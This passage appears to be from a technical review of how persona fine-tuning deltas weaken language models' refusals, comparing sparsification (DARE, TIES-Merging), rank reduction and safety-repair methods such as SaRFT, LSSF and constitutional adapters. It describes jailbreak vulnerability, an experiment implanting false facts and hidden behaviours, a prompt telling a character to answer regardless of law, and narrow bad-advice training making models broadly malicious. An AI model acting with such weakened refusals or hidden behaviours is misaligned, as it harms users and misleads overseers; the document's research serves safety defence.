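|Ŝ − S| ≤ √(2p/(1 − p) × Σ cⱼ² × log(2/γ))

In the example, at p = 0.9, the error is below 0.52 at least 95 percent of the time. If all the signs agree, 0.52 is 13 percent of the signal.

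The limit depends on the size of the contributions, so a delta with large entries produces more noise at the same drop rate. Raising α also increases the noise, which is twice as large at α = 2 as at α = 1.

### How many entries a delta can lose

Yu and colleagues could usually drop 90 percent of a delta's entries with little loss in the skill it was trained for. They could drop more from the deltas of larger models. With 99 percent dropped, the 70-billion-parameter version of WizardMath, a mathematics model, still did well, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed.

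Deng and colleagues found the same limit in other small mathematics models. The table gives their GSM8K scores in percent.

| Model | Full delta | 95% dropped | 99% dropped | 99% dropped, tuned rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 0 | 20.2 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0 | 0 | 0 | 19.2 |

Their remedy, shown in the last column, divides the surviving entries by a number q that is larger than 1 − p. On average, this multiplies the delta by (1 − p)/q, so it also lowers the scale. On BERT, a small and much older language model, the best values of q at a drop rate of 0.99 were about 0.018 for one task and 0.033 for another, which give scales of 0.56 and 0.30.

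Tuned rescaling shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. This helps because less noise reaches the rest of the model, but it would also weaken a persona delta.

DARE fails at much lower drop rates if the delta is large. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with 500 billion more tokens of training on code. When Yu and colleagues subtracted Llama 2 from WizardCoder, many entries in the delta were larger than 0.01, and dropping only 10 percent of the delta's entries reduced the HumanEval score from 63.4 to zero. When they subtracted Code Llama instead, the entries were usually within 0.0002 of zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE works well when entries are within about 0.002 of zero.

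A persona delta should therefore be safest to sparsify when the developer computed it by subtracting the instruct model that the persona model was fine-tuned from, rather than the earlier pretrained model.

Sun and colleagues' Llama deltas are probably small enough. If they used Adam, the usual training algorithm, each of the roughly 470 updates moved a weight by at most about the learning rate. That rate was low and declined during training, so few entries can be much above 0.001. The same estimate for Qwen gives a maximum of about 0.005, although typical entries would be far smaller because successive updates partly cancel.

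For a large delta, keeping the largest entries works better than keeping random ones. Deng and colleagues tested a mathematics model whose delta had an average entry of 0.017. The model scored 64.5 percent on GSM8K with its full delta. After they dropped 30 percent of the entries, it scored 61 percent if they had dropped the smallest ones and zero if they had used DARE, which drops entries at random. For ordinary, smaller deltas, Yu and colleagues found that DARE worked better in most cases, especially at high drop rates.

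LoRA adapters need more care. Deng and colleagues trained adapters for BERT and dropped 90 percent of their parameters. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 94.3 to 48.1 percent, about chance. Tuning the rescaling raised it to 90.3 percent.

One reason may be that an adapter's parameters are the entries of its two thin matrices, and each term in the matrices' product multiplies an entry from one by an entry from the other. At p = 0.9, only 1 percent of the terms survive, each multiplied by 100. The variance of a single term is then 99 times the square of its original value, compared with 9 times if the developer multiplies the matrices first and sparsifies the product. But sparsifying the product generally raises its rank, so the developer can no longer store the result as two thin matrices.

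These scores all measure whether a delta keeps the skill it was trained for. They suggest that a persona would remain after moderate sparsification, but they don't measure whether sparsifying the persona delta would restore any arithmetic ability or refusals that the full delta had removed from an instruct model.

### TIES-Merging

DARE treats each delta separately. TIES-Merging, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TIES-Merging*, combines several deltas and tries to stop them from cancelling one another. It has three steps:

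1. Trim each delta by keeping its largest entries, ignoring sign, and setting the rest to zero.
2. At each weight, add up the surviving entries from all the deltas and take the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have this sign and ignore the others.

The developer multiplies the result by a scale and adds it to the original model. Suppose four personality deltas have these entries at one weight:

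| Delta | Original entry | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Agreeableness | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Openness | −0.0020 | −0.0020 |
| Neuroticism | 0.0001 | 0 |

The trimmed entries add up to 0.0050, so the chosen sign is positive. The merged entry is the average of 0.0040 and 0.0030, which is 0.0035. Openness has no effect on this weight, and neuroticism doesn't count towards the average.

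Yadav and colleagues' default settings for TIES-Merging keep the largest 20 percent of entries and use a scale of 1. With these settings, TIES-Merging beat plain addition by 12 points on one image model but lost by 3.5 points on the smaller of two language models. When they tuned the settings for each method, TIES-Merging won every comparison, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Their language models were versions of T5, much smaller than the chat models in persona experiments.

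The second step of TIES-Merging resolves sign conflicts between deltas. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes that this step does nothing in a merge with only one delta. That leaves trimming and scaling, so TIES-Merging can help a single persona delta only if removing its small entries helps.

Developers can also combine the two methods. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that replaces the trimming step with DARE's random dropping. It also describes DELLA, which drops entries at random with probabilities that depend on their size. If larger entries are more likely to be kept, and each kept entry is divided by its probability of being kept, the average output is still unchanged but the noise can be lower.

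For example, suppose half the entries have size 3, half have size 1, and all the inputs are equal. Dropping every entry with probability 0.5 gives an average variance of 5 per entry. Dropping the large ones with probability 0.25 and the small ones with probability 0.75 removes as many entries but gives an average variance of 3.

### Five personality deltas at once

Sun and colleagues tested DARE and TIES-Merging on persona deltas. They merged one delta for each of the Big Five traits, using a drop rate of 0.5 for DARE and a trimming rate of 0.7 for TIES-Merging. The table shows the average correlation between each delta's scale and the strength of its trait. They measured the trait through questionnaire answers and through word choice in a self-introduction.

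| Method | Llama, questionnaire | Llama, word choice | Qwen, questionnaire | Qwen, word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Plain addition with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES-Merging with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |
| Persona prompt, no delta | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |

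DARE gave modestly better control over the traits. On the questionnaire, the correlation rose for nine of the ten trait-model combinations, and Llama's openness stayed level. But a prompt describing all five traits did much better on the questionnaire than any of the merges, with no change to the weights.

DARE preserves each delta on average, including the part it shares with the others, which doesn't support Sun and colleagues' suggestion that it helps by thinning out what the five deltas have in common. At a drop rate of 0.5, it lowers the cosine similarity between two deltas from 0.3 to about 0.15, but only because it adds random noise that makes each delta longer.

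Tuning may explain some of the gain, because the researchers tried five drop rates and compared the resulting trait correlations, while plain addition had no similar setting to adjust. A nonlinear effect inside the model could also contribute. Repeating the merge with several random sets of dropped entries would show how much the result depends on chance.

TIES-Merging helped little on Llama and badly weakened control on Qwen. Its rule for choosing signs may be one reason. When several deltas share a conversational style, that style can determine the sign at many weights, and the rule then discards trait values with the opposite sign. This would strengthen the shared style and weaken the separate traits.

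Yu and colleagues had mixed results with TIES-Merging too. When they merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, plain addition scored 66.3 percent on GSM8K, TIES-Merging 15.8, and TIES-Merging with DARE 36.2. The mathematics model alone scored 64.2. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, TIES-Merging scored slightly higher than plain addition both with and without DARE, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the loss in mathematics.

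Sun and colleagues used correlations to measure control over personality, but they didn't report separate AlpacaEval scores for each merging method. It is therefore unclear whether DARE changed the point at which five combined deltas began to harm instruction following. They also used DARE to add personality to the Korean model and TIES-Merging to add it to the vision-language model, so sparsification might have contributed to the small losses in those models.

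### Why sparsification may not restore refusals

A sparsified delta might reduce refusals less than the original simply because it is weaker. To check for this, a developer can measure how far it still moves the model in the direction of the original delta. If φ is the original and φ̂ the sparsified version, the effective scale is

α_eff = (φ̂ · φ) / (φ · φ)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The table gives approximate values. The rows that keep the largest entries assume that the entries follow a bell curve.

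| Treatment of the delta | Effective scale | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| DARE, 50% dropped | 1 | 1.4 |
| DARE, 90% dropped | 1 | 3.2 |
| 90% dropped at random, no rescaling | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Largest 20% kept, no rescaling | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Largest 30% kept, then divided by 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Random dropping without rescaling is a noisy way to lower α. The last row helps explain a result from Yu and colleagues, who kept the largest 30 percent of delta entries in 7-billion-parameter models. GSM8K accuracy was 46.7 percent without rescaling and 0.4 percent with it. Large entries already account for most of the delta, so enlarging them pushes the model far beyond its fine-tuned state.

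The table also shows that length is a poor measure of a sparsified delta's strength. After DARE at p = 0.9, the delta is more than three times as long, but it moves the model no further in the original direction. Anyone who reports the relative change in the weights should also give the effective scale.

A merging method can look safe because its effective scale is very low. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen3 models. On 16 tests of knowledge and reasoning, TIES-Merging stayed close to the original models' scores, while plain addition eventually beat them, generally by less than 1 percent.

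Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10 percent of entries for TIES-Merging and then multiplied the merged result by 0.1. For a single delta, the effective scale would be about 0.04, so scores on the 16 tests probably stayed level because the models had hardly changed. None of the tests measured refusals.

DARE doesn't have this problem because it keeps the effective scale at about 1, but for the same reason it doesn't tend to remove harmful parts of the delta. Suppose a persona weakens refusals through small changes to a million weights, all contributing equally. At a drop rate of 0.9, DARE would delete about 900,000 of these changes and make the rest ten times as large. Their total contribution would typically change by only about 0.3 percent, so the weakened refusals would persist, as would the persona.

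The noise could still disrupt the computation that leads to a refusal. It could also make some harmful answers incoherent, and an automatic judge could wrongly score those answers as safe. The derivation gives no reason to expect these effects to make the model safer overall.

Keeping only the largest entries, by contrast, favours some changes over others. This would help preserve refusals if the persona depended mainly on large entries and the loss of refusals on small ones. If the opposite were true, the developer would lose the persona first. Ponkshe and colleagues could not separate harmful training from useful training, which is a reason for caution, although they removed directions rather than small entries.

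A fair test would scale the full and sparsified deltas to produce the same trait score, then compare how often the resulting models refuse harmful and harmless requests. For methods that drop entries at random, it should include several versions with different entries dropped. If the sparsified delta still did better, a weaker persona would not explain the gain.

### Lowering the rank

Rank reduction removes whole directions of change instead of separate entries. The standard method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the update to a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

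ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern detects one direction in the layer's input, v, and responds by moving the output along another direction, u. The number σ gives the pattern's strength, and the patterns run from strongest to weakest. Reducing the rank to 1 keeps only the first:

ΔW₁x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁

A rank-one delta can shift a layer's output along only one line, by an amount that depends on the input x. The model as a whole can change in more ways, because an adapter usually modifies many matrices, each with its own rank-one delta.

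Going from rank 64 to rank 1 makes an adapter 64 times smaller and can also lower its effective scale. If an update had four patterns with strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the strongest would account for 9/15 of the squared length, so keeping only that pattern would give an effective scale of 0.6.

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues trained their trait adapters at rank 64 and then tried lower ranks. The change in personality and the model's performance remained strong even at rank 1. Much of what these adapters learn about a trait therefore seems to fit in a rank-1 update to each matrix. This may not hold for a character with a detailed biography, since KuaiRP's adapters learned style easily but few facts.

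The result is encouraging for storage but is weaker evidence about the effects on capability and refusals. Baines and colleagues list possible harm from lower rank as an open question, so strong performance on their tests doesn't establish that the reduced adapters leave refusals intact. They also ask whether trait adapters can be trained at low rank from the start.

Outside persona work, *Writing Weights or Training Them* (2026) describes an adapter trained directly at rank 1, with 676,416 trainable parameters, or 0.09 percent of the model's total. With this adapter, the model scored almost perfectly on two spatial reasoning tasks when the training examples included the intermediate steps. An adapter this small can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so low rank alone does not guarantee that refusals will be preserved.

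Rank doesn't limit the size of a change. A rank-1 update can move the weights as far as a full-rank one if its singular value σ₁ is large enough. Zhao and colleagues' rank-32 role-play adapters reduced Gemma's refusals more than full fine-tuning did, possibly because they were trained at a higher learning rate.

The effect of rank reduction on refusals probably depends on why the delta weakens them. If the cause is general drift spread over many weak patterns, removing those patterns could restore some refusals while keeping most of the persona. If the persona itself suppresses refusals, the strongest pattern may produce both effects, and refusals would remain weakened even at rank 1. Testing the same adapter at ranks 64, 16, 4 and 1, with the scale adjusted to keep the trait score constant, would help distinguish these possibilities.

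## Training and repair methods that reduce the losses

Lowering a delta's scale weakens all its effects, including the persona. Developers who can retrain the delta may get better results. In tests on ten characters, a training method called SaRFT prevented more than half of the refusal loss that ordinary role-play training causes, with little loss in role-play scores. Methods that add safety back to finished weights have produced larger gains, but researchers tested most of them on models fine-tuned for tasks such as news classification.

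The results for SaRFT and the methods compared with it are about persona deltas applied at full strength. Most of the other evidence is about fine-tuning and merging in general.

### How SaRFT works

Zhao and colleagues introduced SaRFT (safety-aware role-play fine-tuning) in their study of RoleBench characters. It trains the model on every answer but adds a penalty that keeps it close to the original model on the answers most likely to weaken refusals.

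To find those answers, the researchers run the original instruct model under two system prompts. The role prompt gives the character's name and profile and tells the model to imitate the character's way of speaking. The unsafe prompt adds that the character is dishonest and disrespectful and must always answer, whatever morality or the law requires. Each training answer y to a question x then gets two scores:

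s_role = log [p_role(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [p_unsafe(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

Here p_ref is the answer's probability with no system prompt. SaRFT selects the answer if s_unsafe is higher than s_role. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million without a prompt, four in a million under the role prompt and six in a million under the unsafe prompt. Then s_role is log 4, or 1.39, and s_unsafe is log 6, or 1.79, so SaRFT selects the answer. Since p_ref appears in both scores, it cancels out, and SaRFT selects any answer that the unsafe instructions make more probable than the role prompt alone does.

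Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

L = L_CE + λ L_KL

The first part is cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. It covers the whole dataset D and falls as each word of the training answers becomes more probable:

L_CE = −Σ_{(x,y) in D} Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is word t of the answer and y_<t is everything before it. The paper prints −Σ p log p instead, evidently by mistake. The probability p of a whole answer is nearly always very small, and minimising −p log p when p is small would make the training answers less likely.

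The second part covers only the selected answers, D_h. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Written word by word, it is

L_KL = Σ_{(x,y) in D_h} Σ_t KL(p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_ref(· | x, y_<t))

The selected answers therefore pull the model both towards the character's words and back towards the original model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues chose λ, which sets the balance, separately for each character, model and training method.

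### What SaRFT preserves

The table compares SaRFT with plain fine-tuning. Refusal rates are averages over AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, and the role-play score measures word overlap with reference answers. All figures are out of 100 and are averages over the ten characters.

| Model and training | Refusals, original | Refusals, plain | Refusals, SaRFT | Role-play, plain | Role-play, SaRFT |
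|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, full | 95.06 | 72.97 | 87.08 | 26.62 | 26.91 |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 95.06 | 83.32 | 93.55 | 27.62 | 26.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 94.31 | 81.31 | 91.98 | 26.44 | 26.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 94.31 | 82.96 | 92.93 | 26.58 | 25.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B, full | 98.10 | 91.44 | 95.15 | 28.58 | 28.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 98.10 | 85.69 | 96.98 | 29.44 | 28.01 |

With full fine-tuning, SaRFT prevented 56 to 82 percent of the refusal loss and left the role-play score almost unchanged. With LoRA, it prevented about 90 percent of the loss but reduced the role-play improvement by 14 to 20 percent.

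Scaling down the delta would probably weaken the persona more than SaRFT does. The fully fine-tuned Llama models refused 76.4 percent of AdvBench prompts on average, and SaRFT raised this to 92.5 percent. If the log-odds of refusal fall in a straight line as α rises, as roughly assumed earlier, a developer would have to lower α to about 0.55 to reach the same rate. That could remove nearly half of the persona, whereas SaRFT's role-play score did not fall. Nobody has compared the two methods directly.

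The role-play score can also miss changes in voice. When a user asked how to make bullets for a printed gun, the SaRFT model playing Stephen Hawking refused in ordinary assistant prose. The SaRFT model playing Gaston kept some of the character's manner when asked about giving bleach to a parent, calling the idea ridiculous before warning that it was dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues did not test how SaRFT affects capability or refusals of harmless requests. SaRFT pulls the model towards the original, so it seems unlikely to add much overrefusal. It may do less to protect capability, because a similar penalty did not protect instruction following when Shi and colleagues trained on short answers, and the RoleBench answers were also short. A developer might need replay as well.

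### How much the selection matters

Zhao and colleagues tested the selection rule by applying the same penalty to other parts of the data. They fully fine-tuned Llama and kept the number of penalised examples the same.

| Examples with the penalty | Refusals | Jailbreaks refused | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 72.97 | 46.10 | 26.62 |
| Random | 82.86 | 46.42 | 25.64 |
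| Only examples that SaRFT did not select | 82.26 | 49.38 | 25.81 |
| SaRFT's selection | 87.08 | 62.48 | 26.91 |

A penalty on random examples produced about 70 percent of SaRFT's gain on direct harmful requests. Most of that gain therefore comes from keeping the model close to the original on some of the data, regardless of which examples are used. SaRFT's rule for selecting examples adds about 4 points on these requests and avoids a small loss in role-play. The rule matters much more for jailbreaks, where the random penalty had almost no effect and SaRFT gained 16 points.

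Other changes to training worked less well. Mixing in a few safety examples changed refusal rates by between −4 and +4 points across the three models and two training methods. Freezing the layers that seem most important for safety raised Llama's refusal rate to 78.13 with full fine-tuning but lowered it slightly with LoRA. SEAL, which trains a ranker to favour safe examples, matched SaRFT's refusal rate on Llama with LoRA, but its role-play score was 2 points lower and it needed separate safety data.

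Two further baselines change how the role-play model chooses each word without changing its weights. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt meant to elicit bad behaviour, then suppresses the words that this prompt makes more likely. It raised the Llama models' refusal rate to 94.48, almost the original rate, but kept only about 40 percent of the improvement in role-play. Self-CD reached 77.53 and kept about half. It was designed to reduce overrefusal, so its weak result isn't surprising. ROSE may suit a product where refusals matter more than role-play quality, though it requires extra computation for every word.

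### Adding safety back to the weights

A developer who has only a finished persona model can't retrain it. They can instead repair it with weight arithmetic, by adding a safety vector in the same way as a persona delta.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, made their safety vector by damaging a safe model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the damaged weights from the originals:

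δ_safe = θ_instruct − θ_harmful

An earlier method, RESTA, adds this whole vector to a fine-tuned model. The vector also contains changes unrelated to safety, which can harm other skills, so LSSF tries to keep only the part that matters for refusals:

1. Give the instruct model 128 harmful questions with its own refusals, and record the output of each weight matrix.
2. Standardise the outputs and use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they vary most.
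3. Keep the strongest r directions as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Project the safety vector onto those directions and add the result to the fine-tuned model.

With φ as the fine-tuned model's delta and β as the strength of the repair, each weight matrix becomes

W′ = W_instruct + φ + βUUᵀδ_safe

(LSSF can also give extra weight to the strongest directions.)

LSSF chooses how many directions to keep separately for each matrix. If direction i has strength σᵢ, its share of the total squared strength is pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ². LSSF adds up −pᵢ log pᵢ, starting from the strongest direction, until the sum passes a chosen fraction η of the full sum over all directions. With shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the first direction contributes 28 percent of the full sum and the first two contribute 58 percent, so LSSF would keep two directions at η = 0.5.

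The table shows the results for Llama. The task score is accuracy for the two classification tasks and BLEU, a measure of word overlap, for medical answers. All figures are out of 100.

| Fine-tuning task | Task score: no repair | RESTA | LSSF | AdvBench: no repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 86 | 69 | 85 | 4 | 51 | 100 |
| Yahoo question topics | 63 | 25 | 64 | 4 | 33 | 100 |
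| Medical answers | 44 | 18 | 42 | 11 | 91 | 99 |

LSSF restored refusals almost completely with little loss in task performance. RESTA also worked fairly well on Qwen, so the advantage of LSSF's projection over RESTA depends on the model.

Refusals before the repair were much lower than in any of Zhao and colleagues' role-play averages, apparently because the training data included harmful examples. The safety vector came from reversing the same kind of training, which may make these models unusually easy to repair. Zhou and colleagues measured refusals with Llama Guard's safety labels, so some harmless replies may have counted as refusals. Their main experiments also didn't measure overrefusal, which is important to check when scores are near-perfect.

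Zhou and colleagues report more encouraging results on capability tests. They trained Llama on a jailbreak dataset to make it safer, which raised its AdvBench score from 87 to 98 but lowered its IFEval score from 82 to 35 and its BIG-Bench Hard score from 68 to 20. Adding only the projected part of that change to the original model also gave an AdvBench score of 98, with no loss on either capability test. With DARE, the IFEval score was 46.

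Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a small subspace separate from general skills, while Ponkshe and colleagues failed to find one. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups looked for different things. A projection can be useful even if the subspace isn't exclusive to safety. It may preserve skills partly by making the added change smaller, so comparing it with a random projection of the same rank and length would help show how much the chosen directions matter.

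The safety vector could make a villain persona milder if the villain's delta shares changes with the harmful training that the vector reverses. The closest test on personas is Zhao and colleagues' comparison of SaRFT with SafeLoRA, which projects parts of a finished adapter onto a subspace related to safety training. SafeLoRA raised refusal rates by only 1.6 to 3.3 points, far less than SaRFT did, and lowered role-play scores by less than a point.

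A more targeted repair would restore only the refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes transferring this direction from the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model's weights. That might help if training has weakened the refusal signal, but it could do little if, as Zhong and Li suggest, the persona blocks a signal that is still intact.

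### Constitutional adapters

A safety delta can also come from examples of good judgement that contain no harmful requests. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had a language model write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. They generated a matching control set from a handbook about careful work, which contained nothing about values. They trained a rank-4 adapter on each set and added the difference to an instruct model:

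θ′ = θ_instruct + α(φ_constitution − φ_control)

Subtracting the control removes much of what the two sets share, such as format and tone. On Qwen3.5-4B, the constitution adapters improved defence against multi-turn jailbreaks by about 15 points, and the difference between the adapters improved it by about 30 points.

At α = 1, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 points, and coding and tool calling got worse, while MMLU and GSM8K scores changed little. Lowering α reduced these refusals but also weakened the defence.

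Lowet and Kurzeja's main experiments didn't include models with a persona delta, so they don't show that a constitutional adapter can repair such a model. Their control adapters were trained on text with no values content, yet they weakened jailbreak defence and reduced refusals of harmless requests. This is further evidence that training can lower refusals without any persona.

Subtracting a control adapter might remove unwanted changes from a persona delta, but Baines and colleagues' attempt to remove a shared direction also removed the traits.

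### The training objective and the amount of training

The training objective can also affect safety. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same harmless tasks, using rank-16 LoRA adapters and 25,000 to 800,000 training tokens. They tested each model with five jailbreak prompts.

At 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the objectives hardly differed in safety. At 200,000 and above, supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the models increasingly vulnerable, while ORPO and inoculation prompting did better. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a term that makes a safe answer more probable than an unsafe one. Inoculation prompting explicitly requests bad behaviour in some of the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request.

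After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 73.5 percent of the mathematics problems when trained with inoculation prompting and 60.0 percent when trained with ORPO. Jailbreaks succeeded 9.3 percent of the time against the first model and 8.7 percent against the second. Inoculation prompting looks like the better choice here because its model was 13.5 points more accurate and only slightly less safe.

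The evidence for KL penalties is weaker than Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest. They describe the penalties as limiting vulnerability, but attack success on their GSM8K models, averaged over all training budgets, was 11.5 percent with the penalty and 8.5 percent with plain supervised fine-tuning. Their coefficient was only 0.001, and they applied the penalty to all the data. SaRFT used much larger coefficients for some characters and applied the penalty selectively, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

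Persona training often falls in the range where the objectives diverged. A RoleBench character has about 1,700 examples with up to 128 answer tokens each, or at most about 220,000 in total. Sun and colleagues made three passes through 10,000 dialogues, which is more than 800,000 tokens if the dialogues average 27 tokens each. Stopping earlier might therefore preserve some refusals, but it would also weaken the persona.

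Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured unintended changes in personality. After training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting, models agreed more with statements expressing narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. ORPO and the KL penalty prevented any measurable change. But a persona delta is supposed to change personality, and a KL penalty on all the data could weaken the persona along with the side effects, which is a reason to apply it selectively.

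*RefusalGuard* (2026) protects refusal more directly, by preserving during fine-tuning the internal representations linked to it. Attack success stayed close to the original model's, and task performance remained competitive. If the method works for personas, it would leave more of the model free to change.

### Training the delta on the pretrained model

Fine-tuning an instruct model directly disturbs its instruction and refusal training. A developer can instead train the pretrained model it was made from, then add the resulting delta to the instruct model. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed this because direct tuning of instruct models often brought little improvement or made them worse. The two models' weights are very similar, differing by less than 2 percent on average for Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence for Shadow-FT is about task performance and doesn't establish that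 the method protects refusals. *GIFT* (2026) refines the approach by using the instruct model's confidence in each word to weight the pretrained model's training.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call the transfer "grafting". They used it mainly to teach models false facts and hidden behaviours from synthetic documents. The original Qwen3-14B model averaged 78.9 on tests of knowledge, instruction following and tool use. After training on false facts, the grafted model scored 78.1 and a directly trained model scored 66.3, although both learned the facts about equally well.

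The advantage wasn't consistent. Teaching Llama-3.3-70B hidden behaviours lowered its capability by about 6 points with either method, and the grafted model showed the behaviours much less strongly.

Their experiment closest to a persona delta trained on conversations containing bad medical or financial advice. Training on such narrow material can make a model broadly malicious, probably by bringing out a harmful persona. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to unrelated, harmless questions.

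| Training data | Direct, α = 1 | Grafted, α = 1 | Grafted, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 15.0% | 0.13% | 15.8% (α = 3) |
| Risky financial advice | 17.0% | 0% | 12.2% (α = 2.5) |

At its trained strength (α = 1), the grafted delta had almost no effect on the persona, so someone testing only at that scale could have mistaken the missing persona for excellent safety. At the higher scales, the grafted models remained coherent in about 90 percent of replies, whereas the directly trained medical model fell below 80 percent at α = 1.25. Grafting may therefore produce a persona with less loss of coherence, but a fair comparison of losses requires first raising α until the persona is equally strong. Nutter and colleagues also tested harmful and harmless requests from XSTest, but they left those scores out of their capability averages.

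### Keeping the instruct model in charge of the answer

A developer can also avoid merging the weights. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had the fine-tuned model answer first, then gave its reply to the original model, which wrote the final answer. Across 19 pairs of models for mathematics, coding and nutrition, this recovered an average of 94 percent of the lost general capability. For the coding models, IFEval scores had fallen from 75.0 to 45.1, and the method raised them to 74.8.

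The method leaves the original model's refusal training intact, but it may not preserve a persona, because the original model could rewrite the character's reply in its own voice. The instructions also tell the original model to treat the first reply as helpful unless it finds concrete errors, which might encourage it to repeat a villain's harmful answer. Every request also needs two models and two replies.

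### Comparing the methods

SaRFT is the best-supported choice for a developer who can retrain a character and mainly wants to preserve refusals. For a developer who has only a finished delta, lowering α is the simplest option to try first. If that makes the persona too weak, adding a safety vector is worth testing. The table also includes the distillation and replay methods described earlier.

| Method | What it needs | What it protects | Tested on personas? |
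|---|---|---|---|
| Lower α | The finished delta | Refusals, in ordinary fine-tuning; weakens the persona | Yes for capability, but not for refusals |
| SaRFT | Persona data and retraining | Refusals | Yes, ten characters on three models |
| ROSE | Extra computation for each word | Refusals, with a large loss in role-play | Yes, on one model |
| SafeLoRA | The finished adapter and the pretrained and instruct weights | Refusals, slightly | Yes, on three models |
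| LSSF | Harmful examples and the instruct model | Refusals and most task skills | No |
| Constitutional adapter | Two synthetic datasets and two training runs | Jailbreak resistance, with more overrefusal | No |
| ORPO | Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts | Jailbreak resistance in longer training | No |
| Inoculation prompting | Changes to some training prompts | Jailbreak resistance and task skill | No |
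| Delta from the pretrained model | The pretrained weights and a new search for α | Capability, in some tests | Only a harmful persona from bad advice |
| SFT-as-context | Both models for every request | General capability | No |
| Distillation | A role-play teacher and further training | Tool calling | Yes, game characters |
| Replay | The original model's own answers | Written answers and instruction following | No |
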